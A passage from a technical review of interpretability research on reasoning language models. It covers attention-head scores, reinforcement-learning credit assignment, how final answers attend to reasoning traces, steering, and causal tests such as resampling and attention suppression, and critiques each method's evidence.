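To test whether high-FAI tokens affect what follows, Li and colleagues replaced a token with one of the model's other likely choices and let the model continue, always taking the most probable next token. They compared the new continuation with the old one by Jaccard similarity, the number of content words the two share divided by the number that appear in either. Mean similarity was 0.534 after changes at high-FAI positions and 0.631 after changes at low-FAI ones. The high-FAI change had the larger effect in 87.14 per cent of trials, which corresponds to 61 of the 70 problems.

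In one problem, the model must calculate how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days. Its original response begins by restating the question, and "much" has a high FAI. When the researchers changed "much" to "many", the model counted packs of four instead of calculating a price per yogurt, but still reached the correct answer of $75. When they changed it to "long", the model calculated how many days $50 of yogurt would last instead of the 30-day cost. Changing "over", which has a low FAI, to "in" left the rest of the response unchanged.

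These examples also suggest another explanation. "How long" means something different from "how much", while "in 30 days" means the same as "over 30 days". If high-FAI tokens tend to be words whose likely alternatives differ in meaning, replacing them would change the continuation more, regardless of what the attention heads did. A fairer comparison would match positions by how much the replacement changes the meaning. The test also changes the text, not the attention, so it shows that the chosen word matters but not that its influence passes through the global heads. Li and colleagues write at one point that FAI reflects something that causally governs the model's planning, but their evidence better fits their statement elsewhere that attention is not a complete causal account of reasoning.

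### Extra credit in reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues then used the scores in training. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and they multiplied this advantage by 1.5 for selected tokens, whether it was positive or negative. One scheme selected tokens where WAAD changes sharply, and another selected the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest FAI. A combined scheme, which they call coupled rhythm credit, also moved part of an anchor's bonus to the introductory token before it when the anchor had low WAAD. For comparison, they gave the same bonus to random tokens and to tokens with high entropy.

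| Base model and test | GRPO | Random tokens | High-entropy tokens | Combined scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Countdown number puzzle | 52.6% | 55.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, CrossThink-QA | 48.0% | 47.8% | 48.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, five mathematics tests, 1K limit | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, five mathematics tests, 8K limit | 44.8% | 44.7% | 44.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, five mathematics tests, 1K limit | 39.4% | 39.6% | 40.1% | 43.2% |

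The length limits are roughly 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. Giving the bonus to the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of tokens instead cut the 8B model's mathematics average to 32.5 per cent, so the scores contain information useful for training.

It is less clear whether the gains confirm the preplan-and-anchor pattern. Li and colleagues trained with attention weights from the middle third of the layers. When they used the top third instead, the 4B model averaged 36.4 per cent, slightly worse than plain GRPO. Yet the link between WAAD and FAI peaks was strongest in the top third, at 60 per cent above chance, and weakest in the middle third, at 26 per cent. If the pattern produced the gains, the top layers should have given the best results.

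An outside test of WAAD was also less favourable. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to steer a language model's choice of words at a fraction of positions, and compared ways of choosing those positions. Plain entropy worked best in both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, while gains from WAAD were less consistent. This doesn't directly contradict the training results, because the steering was meant to make responses safer and more helpful, not to improve reasoning. The test also had to use the preceding token's WAAD, since the next token had not been generated yet.

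### The same pattern without reasoning training

Li and colleagues found the pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not undergone reinforcement learning or distillation on reasoning traces. They chose it partly to avoid the effects of fine-tuning. Finding look-backs at the start of phrases and anchors that receive heavy attention in a reasoning model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that reasoning training created them. Showing that would require comparing the model with its own base version. Training could still strengthen the pattern or change which tokens become anchors.

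A base model is an imperfect baseline, however. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba followed the first 30 trillion tokens of pretraining with a "reasoning stage" of about 5 trillion, in which it increased the share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also describes a separate reasoning stage for its base model and notes that other public models include such data in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Base may therefore have learned the pattern from worked solutions. Li and colleagues found a similar but looser link in Llama-3.1-8B, where 40 per cent of FAI peaks coincided with or followed a WAAD peak, against 30 per cent by chance. Ordinary prose, such as a news article, would be a useful further control. If the pattern appeared there too, it would have more to do with how text divides into phrases than with reasoning.

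In *Attention as a Compass*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a related measure to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which does have reasoning training. They split each response into steps at the blank lines, summed the attention each step receives from steps at least four later, and used the highest sum from any head as the step's score. Removing attention to a step with a score in the top fifth lowered accuracy on AIME problems more than removing attention to a lower-scoring step. But the sums tend to be higher for early steps because more text follows them, and Liu and colleagues found that early disruptions generally did more damage. Position could therefore explain part of the difference.

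### Steadfast and wavering heads

WAAD and FAI describe where heads read from. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, looked instead at what each head writes to the residual stream while a model works through a multiple-choice question. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) At each token, they multiply the head's output by the table that the model normally uses to turn its final residual stream into token scores. They keep only the scores for the option letters, such as A to D, and turn them into probabilities p_k with a softmax. The entropy

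$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

then shows how evenly the head's output is spread over the options. With four options, it ranges from 0 for a complete preference to 1.39 for none. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) uses "entropy" differently, for how widely a head spreads its attention over earlier tokens, so the two kinds of high-entropy head are unrelated by definition.

Steadfast heads have low option entropy through most of the trace and keep favouring the same answer. Wavering heads have high entropy, with scores that are flat or keep changing. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the entropies in each example to run from 0 to 1. To count as steadfast, a head had to stay below 0.05 for at least 60 per cent of the tokens, including a run of at least ten, and average no more than 0.25. The rule for wavering heads was the reverse. They chose the 30 heads of each type that qualified most often across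 40 sample problems. When they split the problems in half, the two rankings of heads by entropy had a correlation of 0.97.

The labels "steadfast" and "wavering" suggest firm decisions and deliberation, but entropy also depends on how strongly a head writes. If a head gives A a score of 4 and the other three options 0, the entropy is 0.26. If it writes a tenth as strongly, A's score drops to 0.4 and the entropy rises to 1.37, almost the maximum, even though A still scores highest. A wavering head may just have little direct effect on the option letters. Some steadfast heads are in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, where the model has done little computation, so their stable preferences probably aren't decisions about the problem.

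Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned only the 30 wavering heads, which hold less than 1 per cent of the parameters. They compared the results with those from training the whole model, the 30 steadfast heads or 30 random heads. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen3-8B, and left out dedicated reasoning models because they lacked the computing power. The table gives accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

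| Model and test | Untrained | Whole model | Wavering | Steadfast | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, CoT-Collection | 54.2% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 65.9% | 66.4% |
| Llama-2, AQUA-RAT | 20.4% | 27.5% | 25.9% | 24.4% | 22.9% |
| Llama-2, arc-cot | 44.0% | 57.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, CoT-Collection | 79.3% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, AQUA-RAT | 53.1% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 59.4% | 59.9% |
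| Qwen3-8B, arc-cot | 71.0% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 79.3% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as recovering over 98 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. On CoT-Collection, Llama-2's score of 69.6 per cent is 98 per cent of the 70.9 per cent reached with full fine-tuning, but the untrained model already reached 76 per cent of that score. The wavering heads recovered 92 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning on CoT-Collection and 77 per cent on AQUA-RAT.

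They argue that uncertain heads have more to learn, because training barely changes a model that is already confident and correct. After fine-tuning, the entropy of the wavering heads had fallen by 0.098 on average and that of the steadfast heads by 0.012, but the steadfast heads started near zero and had little room to fall. The comparison with random heads is more informative. In Llama-2, the wavering heads scored about three points higher than random heads on every test, and none of three random draws matched them. In Qwen3-8B the lead was only 0.4 to 1.3 points, so almost any 30 heads would have worked nearly as well.

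## How the final answer draws on the reasoning trace

Receiver heads and the token-level scores describe how a model draws on earlier text while it works. The final answer comes after the closing marker, where the model could build on its trace or simply work the problem out again. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied this step in three R1 distilled models, the 8B Llama and the 1.5B and 7B Qwens. (They are a Microsoft team, not the group that sorted heads into steadfast and wavering.)

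They first checked that the trace helps. They suppressed it by filling the space between the markers with a remark that the model had finished thinking. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the distilled models were about ten percentage points more accurate with their own traces than without them. When the Llama model always took the most probable next token, it scored 94.1 per cent with a trace and 77.5 per cent without one. These figures leave out responses that ran past 10,000 tokens or broke the required format, which probably removes many of the hardest problems. Even so, the 77.5 per cent score suggests that many answers don't need the trace.

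### Where the answer's attention goes

Zhang and colleagues analyzed attention in 200 responses per model, 100 to problems from MATH-500 and 100 to real users' requests from WildBench. They divided each text into the start token, the question with its instructions, the trace, the answer and the two markers around the trace. Then they added up each answer token's attention to each part and averaged the totals over all answer tokens, heads and layers.

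Answer tokens attended mostly to the answer itself, and second most to the reasoning trace. The start token received a noticeable share of attention, so the attention sink persists after distillation. The question received little attention, and the two markers received almost none. The WildBench results were similar, though the trace's share varied more between responses.

These are totals, so they depend on the length of each part. With a 100-token question, a 3,000-token trace and a 300-token answer, a token halfway through the answer would give about 92 per cent of its attention to the trace and about 3 per cent to the question if it spread its attention evenly over the preceding text. The question's low share may therefore partly reflect its length, as Zhang and colleagues note.

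The same arithmetic weakens their suggestion that the markers only separate the parts rather than store information. If the 3,000 trace tokens shared 30 per cent of the attention and a marker got 1 per cent, the marker would receive 100 times as much as the average trace token. *Think Clearly* (2025) found that reasoning tokens that contribute to the answer tend to have strong attention links with the closing marker. Because the marker comes after the trace, it must be attending to those tokens. It could therefore collect information from the trace, but this would help only if later tokens used that information.

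Averaging over heads also affects which parts of the trace appear important. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that average attention is highest at the beginning and end of the trace and weak in the middle. Removing a stretch from the middle also changed the answer less than removing the beginning or the end. Some individual heads, however, shift their attention along the trace from one end towards the other.

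### Reasoning-focus heads

Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's heads by the share of attention from the answer that goes to the reasoning trace. They named the top ten, which were mostly in the middle layers, reasoning-focus heads. Ten heads is about 1 per cent of the Llama model's 1,024 but 3 per cent of the smallest Qwen's 336, so the cut-off is stricter for larger models. Eight of the top ten on MATH-500 were also in the top ten on WildBench, which suggests that the ranking does not depend much on the subject.

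Trace length also distorts this ranking. Head 22 in the first layer (layer 0) of the Llama model gives a large share of its attention to the trace, but it scores well only because the trace is long, since it spreads that attention almost evenly over earlier tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. Zhang and colleagues found such heads by looking at their attention patterns, which had no visible structure. The score alone cannot be used to distinguish them from heads that focus on particular passages.

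The middle-layer heads, by contrast, typically produce a diagonal line in a plot with answer tokens as rows and trace tokens as columns. The first words of the answer attend to the beginning of the trace, and later words attend further along. Zhang and colleagues plotted one head from each of three models on three problems. The line appears in most of the nine plots and often stops near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". Some plots also have parallel lines that tend to start and stop at such words. In two plots, however, the line continues past the first of these words, because a model can also interrupt a solution to recheck a single step.

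Zhang and colleagues conclude that these heads track the course of the reasoning and recognise alternative solutions. But the answer usually restates a solution from the trace, which could produce the same diagonal pattern. A head that attends to the passage matching the current step would move through the trace in order and stop where that solution ends. "Wait" often comes just after a finished solution, so the line would break there even if the word had no effect on the head. Parallel lines would appear wherever the trace repeats the same steps as a check. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes a diagonal like this in Qwen3-8B when the model copies a span of earlier text. Answers that present the steps in a different order from the trace would be a useful test. If the line broke into pieces that followed the reordered steps,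 the head would be looking up matching passages.

### Induction heads and retrieval heads

Researchers already knew of two kinds of attention head that help a model copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. When the current token has appeared before, the head attends to the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head would attend to "sat". An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the token after it.

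A retrieval head copies requested information out of a long text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answers. They count a head as copying a token when the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the same token the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the sentence's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. They classify a head as a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1, which covers about 3 to 6 per cent of heads in the models they tested.

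Zhang and colleagues compared the ten strongest heads of each kind with their reasoning-focus heads, found minimal overlap, and suggest that they may have found a new pattern. The comparison is narrow. At Wu and colleagues' threshold, a model with 1,024 heads would have roughly 30 to 60 retrieval heads, so a list of ten leaves most of them out. Both tests look for exact repetition, so a head that helps the model restate a step in other words could fail them while serving much the same function. Retrieval heads seem to matter for written reasoning. When Wu and colleagues disabled them in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, performance fell significantly if the model wrote out its steps but hardly changed if it answered directly.

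Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, used a different method to find useful heads. They took correct responses to 300 fairly easy questions and had three language models label each step of the trace as essential or redundant, keeping only the unanimous labels. They then scored each step by the average attention its tokens received from the answer, so that long steps had no advantage. When they compared pairs of one essential and one redundant step, the best heads in the 1.5B and 7B Qwen students scored the essential step higher in 95 and 96 per cent of pairs, respectively. Most heads were at or below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

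This result is better evidence of selection than a large total share of attention. Still, redundant steps are often late re-checks of a finished solution, so a head that simply attended more to early text would also rank many pairs correctly. The result is also consistent with these heads looking up the solution that the answer restates. Nie and colleagues found that removing high-scoring steps hurt answers to harder AIME problems, while removing low-scoring ones had little effect, so the scores are useful beyond the easy questions that supplied the labels.

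### The "C is 0" case

Zhang and colleagues also used a reasoning-focus head to investigate a mistake. The problem was to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) and give the result in the form Ar² + Br + C. The correct answer is 6r² − 4r − 24. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered 6r² − 4r after writing "C is 0" in its trace.

Zhang and colleagues looked at which earlier tokens the model attended to when it misstated the constant. Averaged over all heads, attention went mostly to nearby words. Head 2 in layer 16, however, gave about five times the average weight to an earlier remark, "But 0r^3 is just 0, so we can ignore that". Zhang and colleagues infer that the model confused the vanished r³ term with the constant. The same head also attended to the correct −24, so they suggest that the information was available and that a later feed-forward layer may have mishandled it.

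The transcript makes this diagnosis less certain. The model expands both brackets correctly and has −24 in the combined expression. It then drops the constant when collecting the r³, r and r² terms, and writes the total as 0r³ + 6r² − 4r. Its later statement that "C is 0" correctly describes this total, and a reader can find the slip without attention weights. The head may still show which passage the model used when it filled in C. Checking this would require changing the remark about 0r³ and seeing whether the model still wrote "C is 0". Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to run causal tests, but on invented comparison questions, not on this trace.

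### The attention centroid

Because the diagonal line is hard to compare by eye across hundreds of responses, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, turned it into a set of measurements and tested whether it is associated with correct answers. They studied the 8B Llama and 7B Qwen students and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, mostly on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, using attention from the middle-to-late layers.

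Their basic measure is the attention centroid, the average position in the trace that an answer token attends to. They take the token's weights on the trace alone and rescale them to sum to one. If the trace has T tokens, the centroid of answer token i is

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{j}{T}\,\tilde P_{ij}$$

where P̃_ij is the rescaled weight on trace token j. With four trace tokens, the positions are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An answer token with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a centroid of 0.175 + 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.1 = 0.40. Reversing the weights gives 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.7 = 0.85. If these are the first and second tokens of a two-token answer, the centroid moves forward through the trace as the answer proceeds.

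Rescaling removes the attention sink, but it also removes any difference between a token that places half its attention on the trace and one that places 2 per cent there. The centroid, or average position, can also hide attention that is split between two parts of the trace. If a trace solves a problem in its first half and repeats the solution in its second, a head that attends equally to both copies of each step has a centroid that moves only from about 0.25 to 0.75, even though the head follows both copies perfectly in order.

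### Self-reading quality scores

Chen and colleagues call the orderly pattern "benign self-reading". In this pattern, the centroid moves steadily forward, and attention keeps returning to key passages such as the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusion. Geometric scores measure the forward movement, and semantic scores measure the attention to key passages.

One geometric score is the correlation between a token's place in the answer and its centroid. Another measures how far the centroids fall from a perfect diagonal:

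$$1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}(y_i-x_i)^2}$$

Here A is the number of answer tokens and x_i = i/A is the place of token i in the answer. In the two-token example the places are 0.5 and 1, so the centroids are off by 0.10 and 0.15 and the score is about 0.87. This measure is easy to score well on. In a long answer, a centroid that stayed in the middle of the trace throughout would still get about 0.71. The third score counts how many short, overlapping windows of the answer show forward movement among the most attended positions. It can detect local order that the other two miss.

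For the semantic scores, language models such as GPT-5 label parts of the trace as good (for example, constraints and correct intermediate steps) or bad (wrong calculations and misleading branches). Chen and colleagues then take the tenth of trace tokens that receive the most attention from the answer and calculate how much of that attention falls on good and bad parts. They do a similar calculation for attention from key answer tokens, such as the final number. The last two scores are higher when the answer gives modest extra attention to the first and last 5 per cent of the trace, where Hwang and colleagues found peaks.

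The semantic scores depend on the quality of the trace as well as on how the answer uses it. A trace without errors has no bad parts to attend to, so it scores well on that count however the answer uses it. Part of any link between these scores and correctness therefore comes from how the scores are defined. The geometric scores avoid this problem because they do not depend on the trace's content.

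### Orderly attention and correct answers

Human ratings provide the clearest evidence of a link. Three people judged whether each of 200 randomly chosen GSM8K solutions by the Llama model showed the orderly pattern. Chen and colleagues counted a solution as disputed unless all three agreed, and repeated the exercise with 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions.

| Set | Correct, orderly | Correct, not orderly | Incorrect, orderly | Incorrect, not orderly | Disputed |
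|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| Balanced 100 | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 | 0 |

In the random set, 98 per cent of the orderly solutions were correct, against 34 per cent of the others. Most solutions in that set were correct, so a rater who called everything orderly would also have been right most of the time. The balanced set is therefore a better guide to the strength of the link. In that set, the pattern matched correctness in 94 of 100 cases, which is a strong association for a judgement about attention. Chen and colleagues do not mention hiding the correctness of the solutions from the raters, and knowing it could have influenced borderline judgements.

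Problem difficulty could explain the strong association between orderly attention and correct answers, even if orderly attention does not make answers correct. On an easy problem, the model tends to write one short solution and restate it, which gives a clean diagonal and a correct answer. A hard problem leads to false starts and repeated checks, so no single line through the trace matches the answer. The results on MATH-500 fit this explanation. Averaged over 40 correct solutions, the diagonal was broader and less regular than on GSM8K, which Chen and colleagues attribute to longer traces with more detours.

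The timing of the errors also counts against the simple explanation that wrong answers are caused by how the answer attends to the trace. Chen and colleagues report that a wrong answer rarely follows a correct trace. Most wrong answers therefore follow traces that were already wrong, and the answer's attention to the trace cannot have caused those earlier errors, but at most failed to correct them.

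In one of the rare exceptions, Grady gives Gage some red and blue cubes, and the question doesn't make clear whether the 10 red and 12 blue cubes Gage "had" are the amounts before or after the gift. The trace switches between the two readings and finally settles on the expected total of 35. The answer then treats 10 and 12 as the amounts after the gift and gets the total wrong. The answer's centroids move back and forth within one region of the trace. The answer stage lost a correct result here, but the trace was also long and confused, so even this case doesn't separate the effect of disorderly attention from that of an untidy trace.

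Such departures may be more common in other settings. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) edited the conclusions of reasoning traces and gave the edited traces to six open-weight models, four of them R1 distilled models. The models frequently added reasoning in the answer stage, and their final answers often failed to match the edited conclusions. The final answer therefore doesn't always just summarize the trace, and may improve on it or introduce errors.

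### What steering adds

Chen and colleagues tried to change the outcome by steering, or adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it writes. Ordinary steering uses the difference between the average activations of 700 correct and 700 incorrect solutions. Their version starts with 875 of each, then keeps the 80 per cent of correct solutions with the highest self-reading scores and the 80 per cent of incorrect ones with the lowest. It also computes separate vectors for the trace and the answer. The table gives accuracy for the steering variant with the largest gain on GSM8K.

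| Model and test | No steering | Ordinary steering | Steering with self-reading scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 87.8% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 85.8% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GSM8K | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 88.6% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 85.6% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, MATH-500 | 94.2% | 94.4% | 95.2% |

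The largest gain in the main tests is 2.6 percentage points, for the Llama model on GSM8K. Ordinary steering accounts for 1.7 points of this, and the new method adds the other 0.9, or about 12 of the 1,319 test problems. A difference that small could be chance in a single test, but the new method beat ordinary steering in all 27 combinations of model, test and steering technique. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck, even though the combinations share problems and training data.

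It is less clear that better use of the trace produced the gain. The new method changes how solutions are chosen and also uses separate vectors. A control with separate vectors from randomly chosen solutions would distinguish the two effects. The steering also changes the trace. In the Llama model's GSM8K responses, "wait" fell from an average of 9.4 occurrences to 7.6, so some of the improvement may come from tidier reasoning before the answer begins.

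In the most relevant experiment, which steered only the answer and left the trace alone, the Llama model scored 86.6 per cent, compared with 85.8 without steering. An easier problem or a tidier trace cannot explain the difference, but chance could, since it amounts to only about 11 problems. Because the vector separates correct from incorrect solutions, it may also encode other helpful features, such as more careful arithmetic in the answer. Chen and colleagues interpret orderly attention as a sign of the model's internal certainty, and found that full steering raised its average confidence from 82.8 to 84.1 per cent. If they are right, the diagonal could be a by-product of a state that also makes correct answers more likely. Sampling many answers from the same trace, and checking whether those with orderly attention are correct more often, would hold both the problem and the trace constant.

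## Testing whether attended steps influence the outcome

To find out whether an outcome depends on a step the model attends to, researchers have to change the reasoning trace or the model's computation and compare the results. They have rewritten parts of the trace, blocked attention to single sentences, switched off attention heads, and copied internal states from one run to another. These tests measure different kinds of influence, and their results agree only loosely with each other and with attention patterns.

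### Attention, contribution and dependence

An attention weight is the share of a head's attention that goes to a token. The token's contribution is how much of the head's output comes from it, which varies with both the attention weight and the token's value vector. Dependence is how much the outcome, such as the final answer, would change if the token were different or absent.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured contribution by multiplying the attention weight by the vector that the head would write for that token, and taking the length of the result. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also took account of direction, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Their measure for token j's contribution to the output at token i is

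$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

where α_ij is the attention weight, ṽ_j is the vector the head would write for token j, and o_i is the head's total output. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. A head's contributions always sum to one, but some can be negative.

In the invented example below, a head gives an attention sink a weight of 0.6 and two ordinary words 0.2 each. Each vector has only two entries.

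| Token | Weight | Vector | Weight × vector | Length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.6 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.06, 0) | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| First word | 0.2 | (3, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Second word | 0.2 | (1.3, 3) | (0.26, 0.6) | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The output is (0.8, 0.6). The sink has three times the weight of the first word, but the vector it adds is only a tenth as long as the first word's. The sink's contribution is slightly negative because its vector points away from the output.

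Measurements on real models look similar. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined sinks within the image in vision-language models. In models whose layers all attend to the full input, these sinks took 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the output vector's length, and removing them barely changed its direction. In Gemma-4, however, some layers attend only to a limited window and cannot reach the sink in the text. The image sinks there had vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output's direction substantially, so a token that attracts a lot of attention can affect the output.

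The first token is not always the only sink. According to *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), two formatting tokens near the start of the prompt in DeepSeek-14B behave like ordinary tokens until layer 22. After that they closely resemble the first token, whose value vector is smaller than average. Excluding only the first token would leave these two sinks in the analysis.

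Punctuation may be a similar case. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT, an older model that processes text but does not generate it, and found that its heads gave full stops and commas large attention weights but small vectors. Li and colleagues' anchors may include many punctuation marks, so some could contribute less than their attention suggests. But the BERT results may not carry over to reasoning models.

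Cunningham and Cirone tested several measures of token importance by setting the vectors of each measure's highest-ranked tokens to zero and recording how much worse the model predicted the text. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 512 tokens. Removing the tokens ranked highest by contribution weights hurt prediction most, and removing those ranked highest by raw attention hurt it least. The main test excluded attention sinks, so raw attention is a weak measure for ordinary words too. This weakness may or may not be as large in traces of several thousand tokens.

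Contribution still describes only one head or layer. Later layers can cancel a head's output, and the same information can reach the answer by another route, so measuring how much the answer depends on an attended step requires an intervention.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Before reasoning models existed, researchers argued about whether the words a model attends to influence its output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update an internal state as they go. Each network had one attention layer on top and performed a task such as judging whether a film review was positive.

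Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the effect of deleting each word was only about 0.3. They also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. For one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" left the prediction the same. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

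Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained network had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did.

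Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed every word in isolation. When detecting diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the imitator's and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original attention had captured something useful about which words mattered. They concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation of a decision, but that researchers should be cautious about treating it as the only faithful one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) instead recommended saliency methods, which are designed to score the importance of input words.

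The experiments provide little evidence about transformers with dozens of attention layers, but the cause Jain and Wallace suspected is also present in transformers. They thought the recurrent network mixed information from many words before the attention layer, so a large weight on one word could reflect information from another. A transformer's lower layers also mix information from many words.

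### Why forced answers miss planning

One way to measure how much a model's answer depends on each step of its reasoning is to stop the model early and see what it would answer. Bogdan and colleagues interrupted each trace after every sentence, added a phrase that leads straight to a final answer, and sampled 100 answers. They scored each sentence by how much it changed the distribution of answers. Computation sentences had the largest effect.

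This method underestimates the influence of plans. In the base-16 problem, the model decides in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal, but it has not yet done the arithmetic, so the decision cannot improve an answer forced at that point. Forced answers can improve only when the calculation is nearly complete. The method therefore attributes the improvement to the calculation, even if the plan made the calculation almost certain.

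### Resampling from each sentence

Bogdan and colleagues' alternative was to let the model finish. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations, called rollouts, from just before it, so that the model had to write a new sentence in its place. They compared the final answers with those from 100 rollouts that kept the original sentence. Because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, they counted only replacements with a different meaning. A separate language model turned each sentence into a vector, and a pair counted as different if their cosine similarity was below 0.8, the median for such pairs. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of answers:

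$$\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

P(a) is the share of rollouts that give answer a after a different sentence, and Q(a) is the share after the original.

For example, suppose that of the 100 rollouts with the original sentence, 80 give the answer 19 and the other 20 give the answer 20. Of the 100 rollouts without it, 60 begin with a similar sentence, and 48 of those give the answer 19. The other 40 begin differently; 10 of them give the answer 19 and 30 give the answer 20. Using these 40, P is 0.25 for 19 and 0.75 for 20, and the importance is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.8) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.2), or about 0.70. Using all 100 would give 0.13, because the rollouts that begin with a similar sentence hide most of the effect.

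Planning and uncertainty-management sentences had higher counterfactual importance than computation or fact retrieval. For example, Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 of the base-16 trace. Two propose converting the number and led to the right answer. The other three, including a proposal to convert the first few digits to binary, led to wrong answers.

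A sentence can have low counterfactual importance even if the model uses it. For example, if the model would work out 419,430 whatever it wrote at that point, the sentence stating the result scores low, although later steps use the number. Computation sentences also tend to have few replacements with a different meaning, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain.

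The method also takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 rollouts. If the rollouts average half the length of the full 4,208-token trace, the model has to generate about 30 million tokens to analyse a single trace.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including any change in the steps that follow. To isolate more direct links, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text fixed and blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence at a time, in every head and layer. They measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token, using the logarithm of the KL divergence, then averaged the changes within each later sentence. The averages form a table of how strongly each sentence affects each later one.

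These effects are direct only in the sense that the written steps stay the same. Blocking attention to a sentence also changes the model's internal states at the intermediate sentences, and those changes can affect later sentences.

In the base-16 trace, blocking sentence 12 had an unusually strong effect on sentence 66, more than 50 sentences later. Sentence 12 raises the possibility that a leading zero might affect the count, and sentence 66 attributes the conflict between 19 and 20 to leading zeros. The test also linked the first calculation of 419,430, in sentence 32, to the later decision to check it and the conclusion that it was correct.

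Attention suppression has two main weaknesses. First, it can overstate a sentence's importance. Blocking a sentence creates a situation that the model did not meet in training, since the text may refer to a sentence that the model can no longer attend to. Blocking also increases the remaining weights. If a head gives three sentences weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4, so part of the effect may come from extra attention elsewhere. Second, suppression can make a repeated result look unimportant, because blocking one statement of it leaves the others available. The base-16 trace, for example, states 419,430 several times.

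Bogdan and colleagues checked the method against resampling, which does not involve such an unusual internal state. They found an average rank correlation of 0.20 between the two methods' tables of sentence-to-sentence effects. The correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces and rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should make up more of the total. They consider this substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. The correlation is enough to show that the two methods' results are related, but too weak for one method to replace the other.

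### How well attention predicts influence

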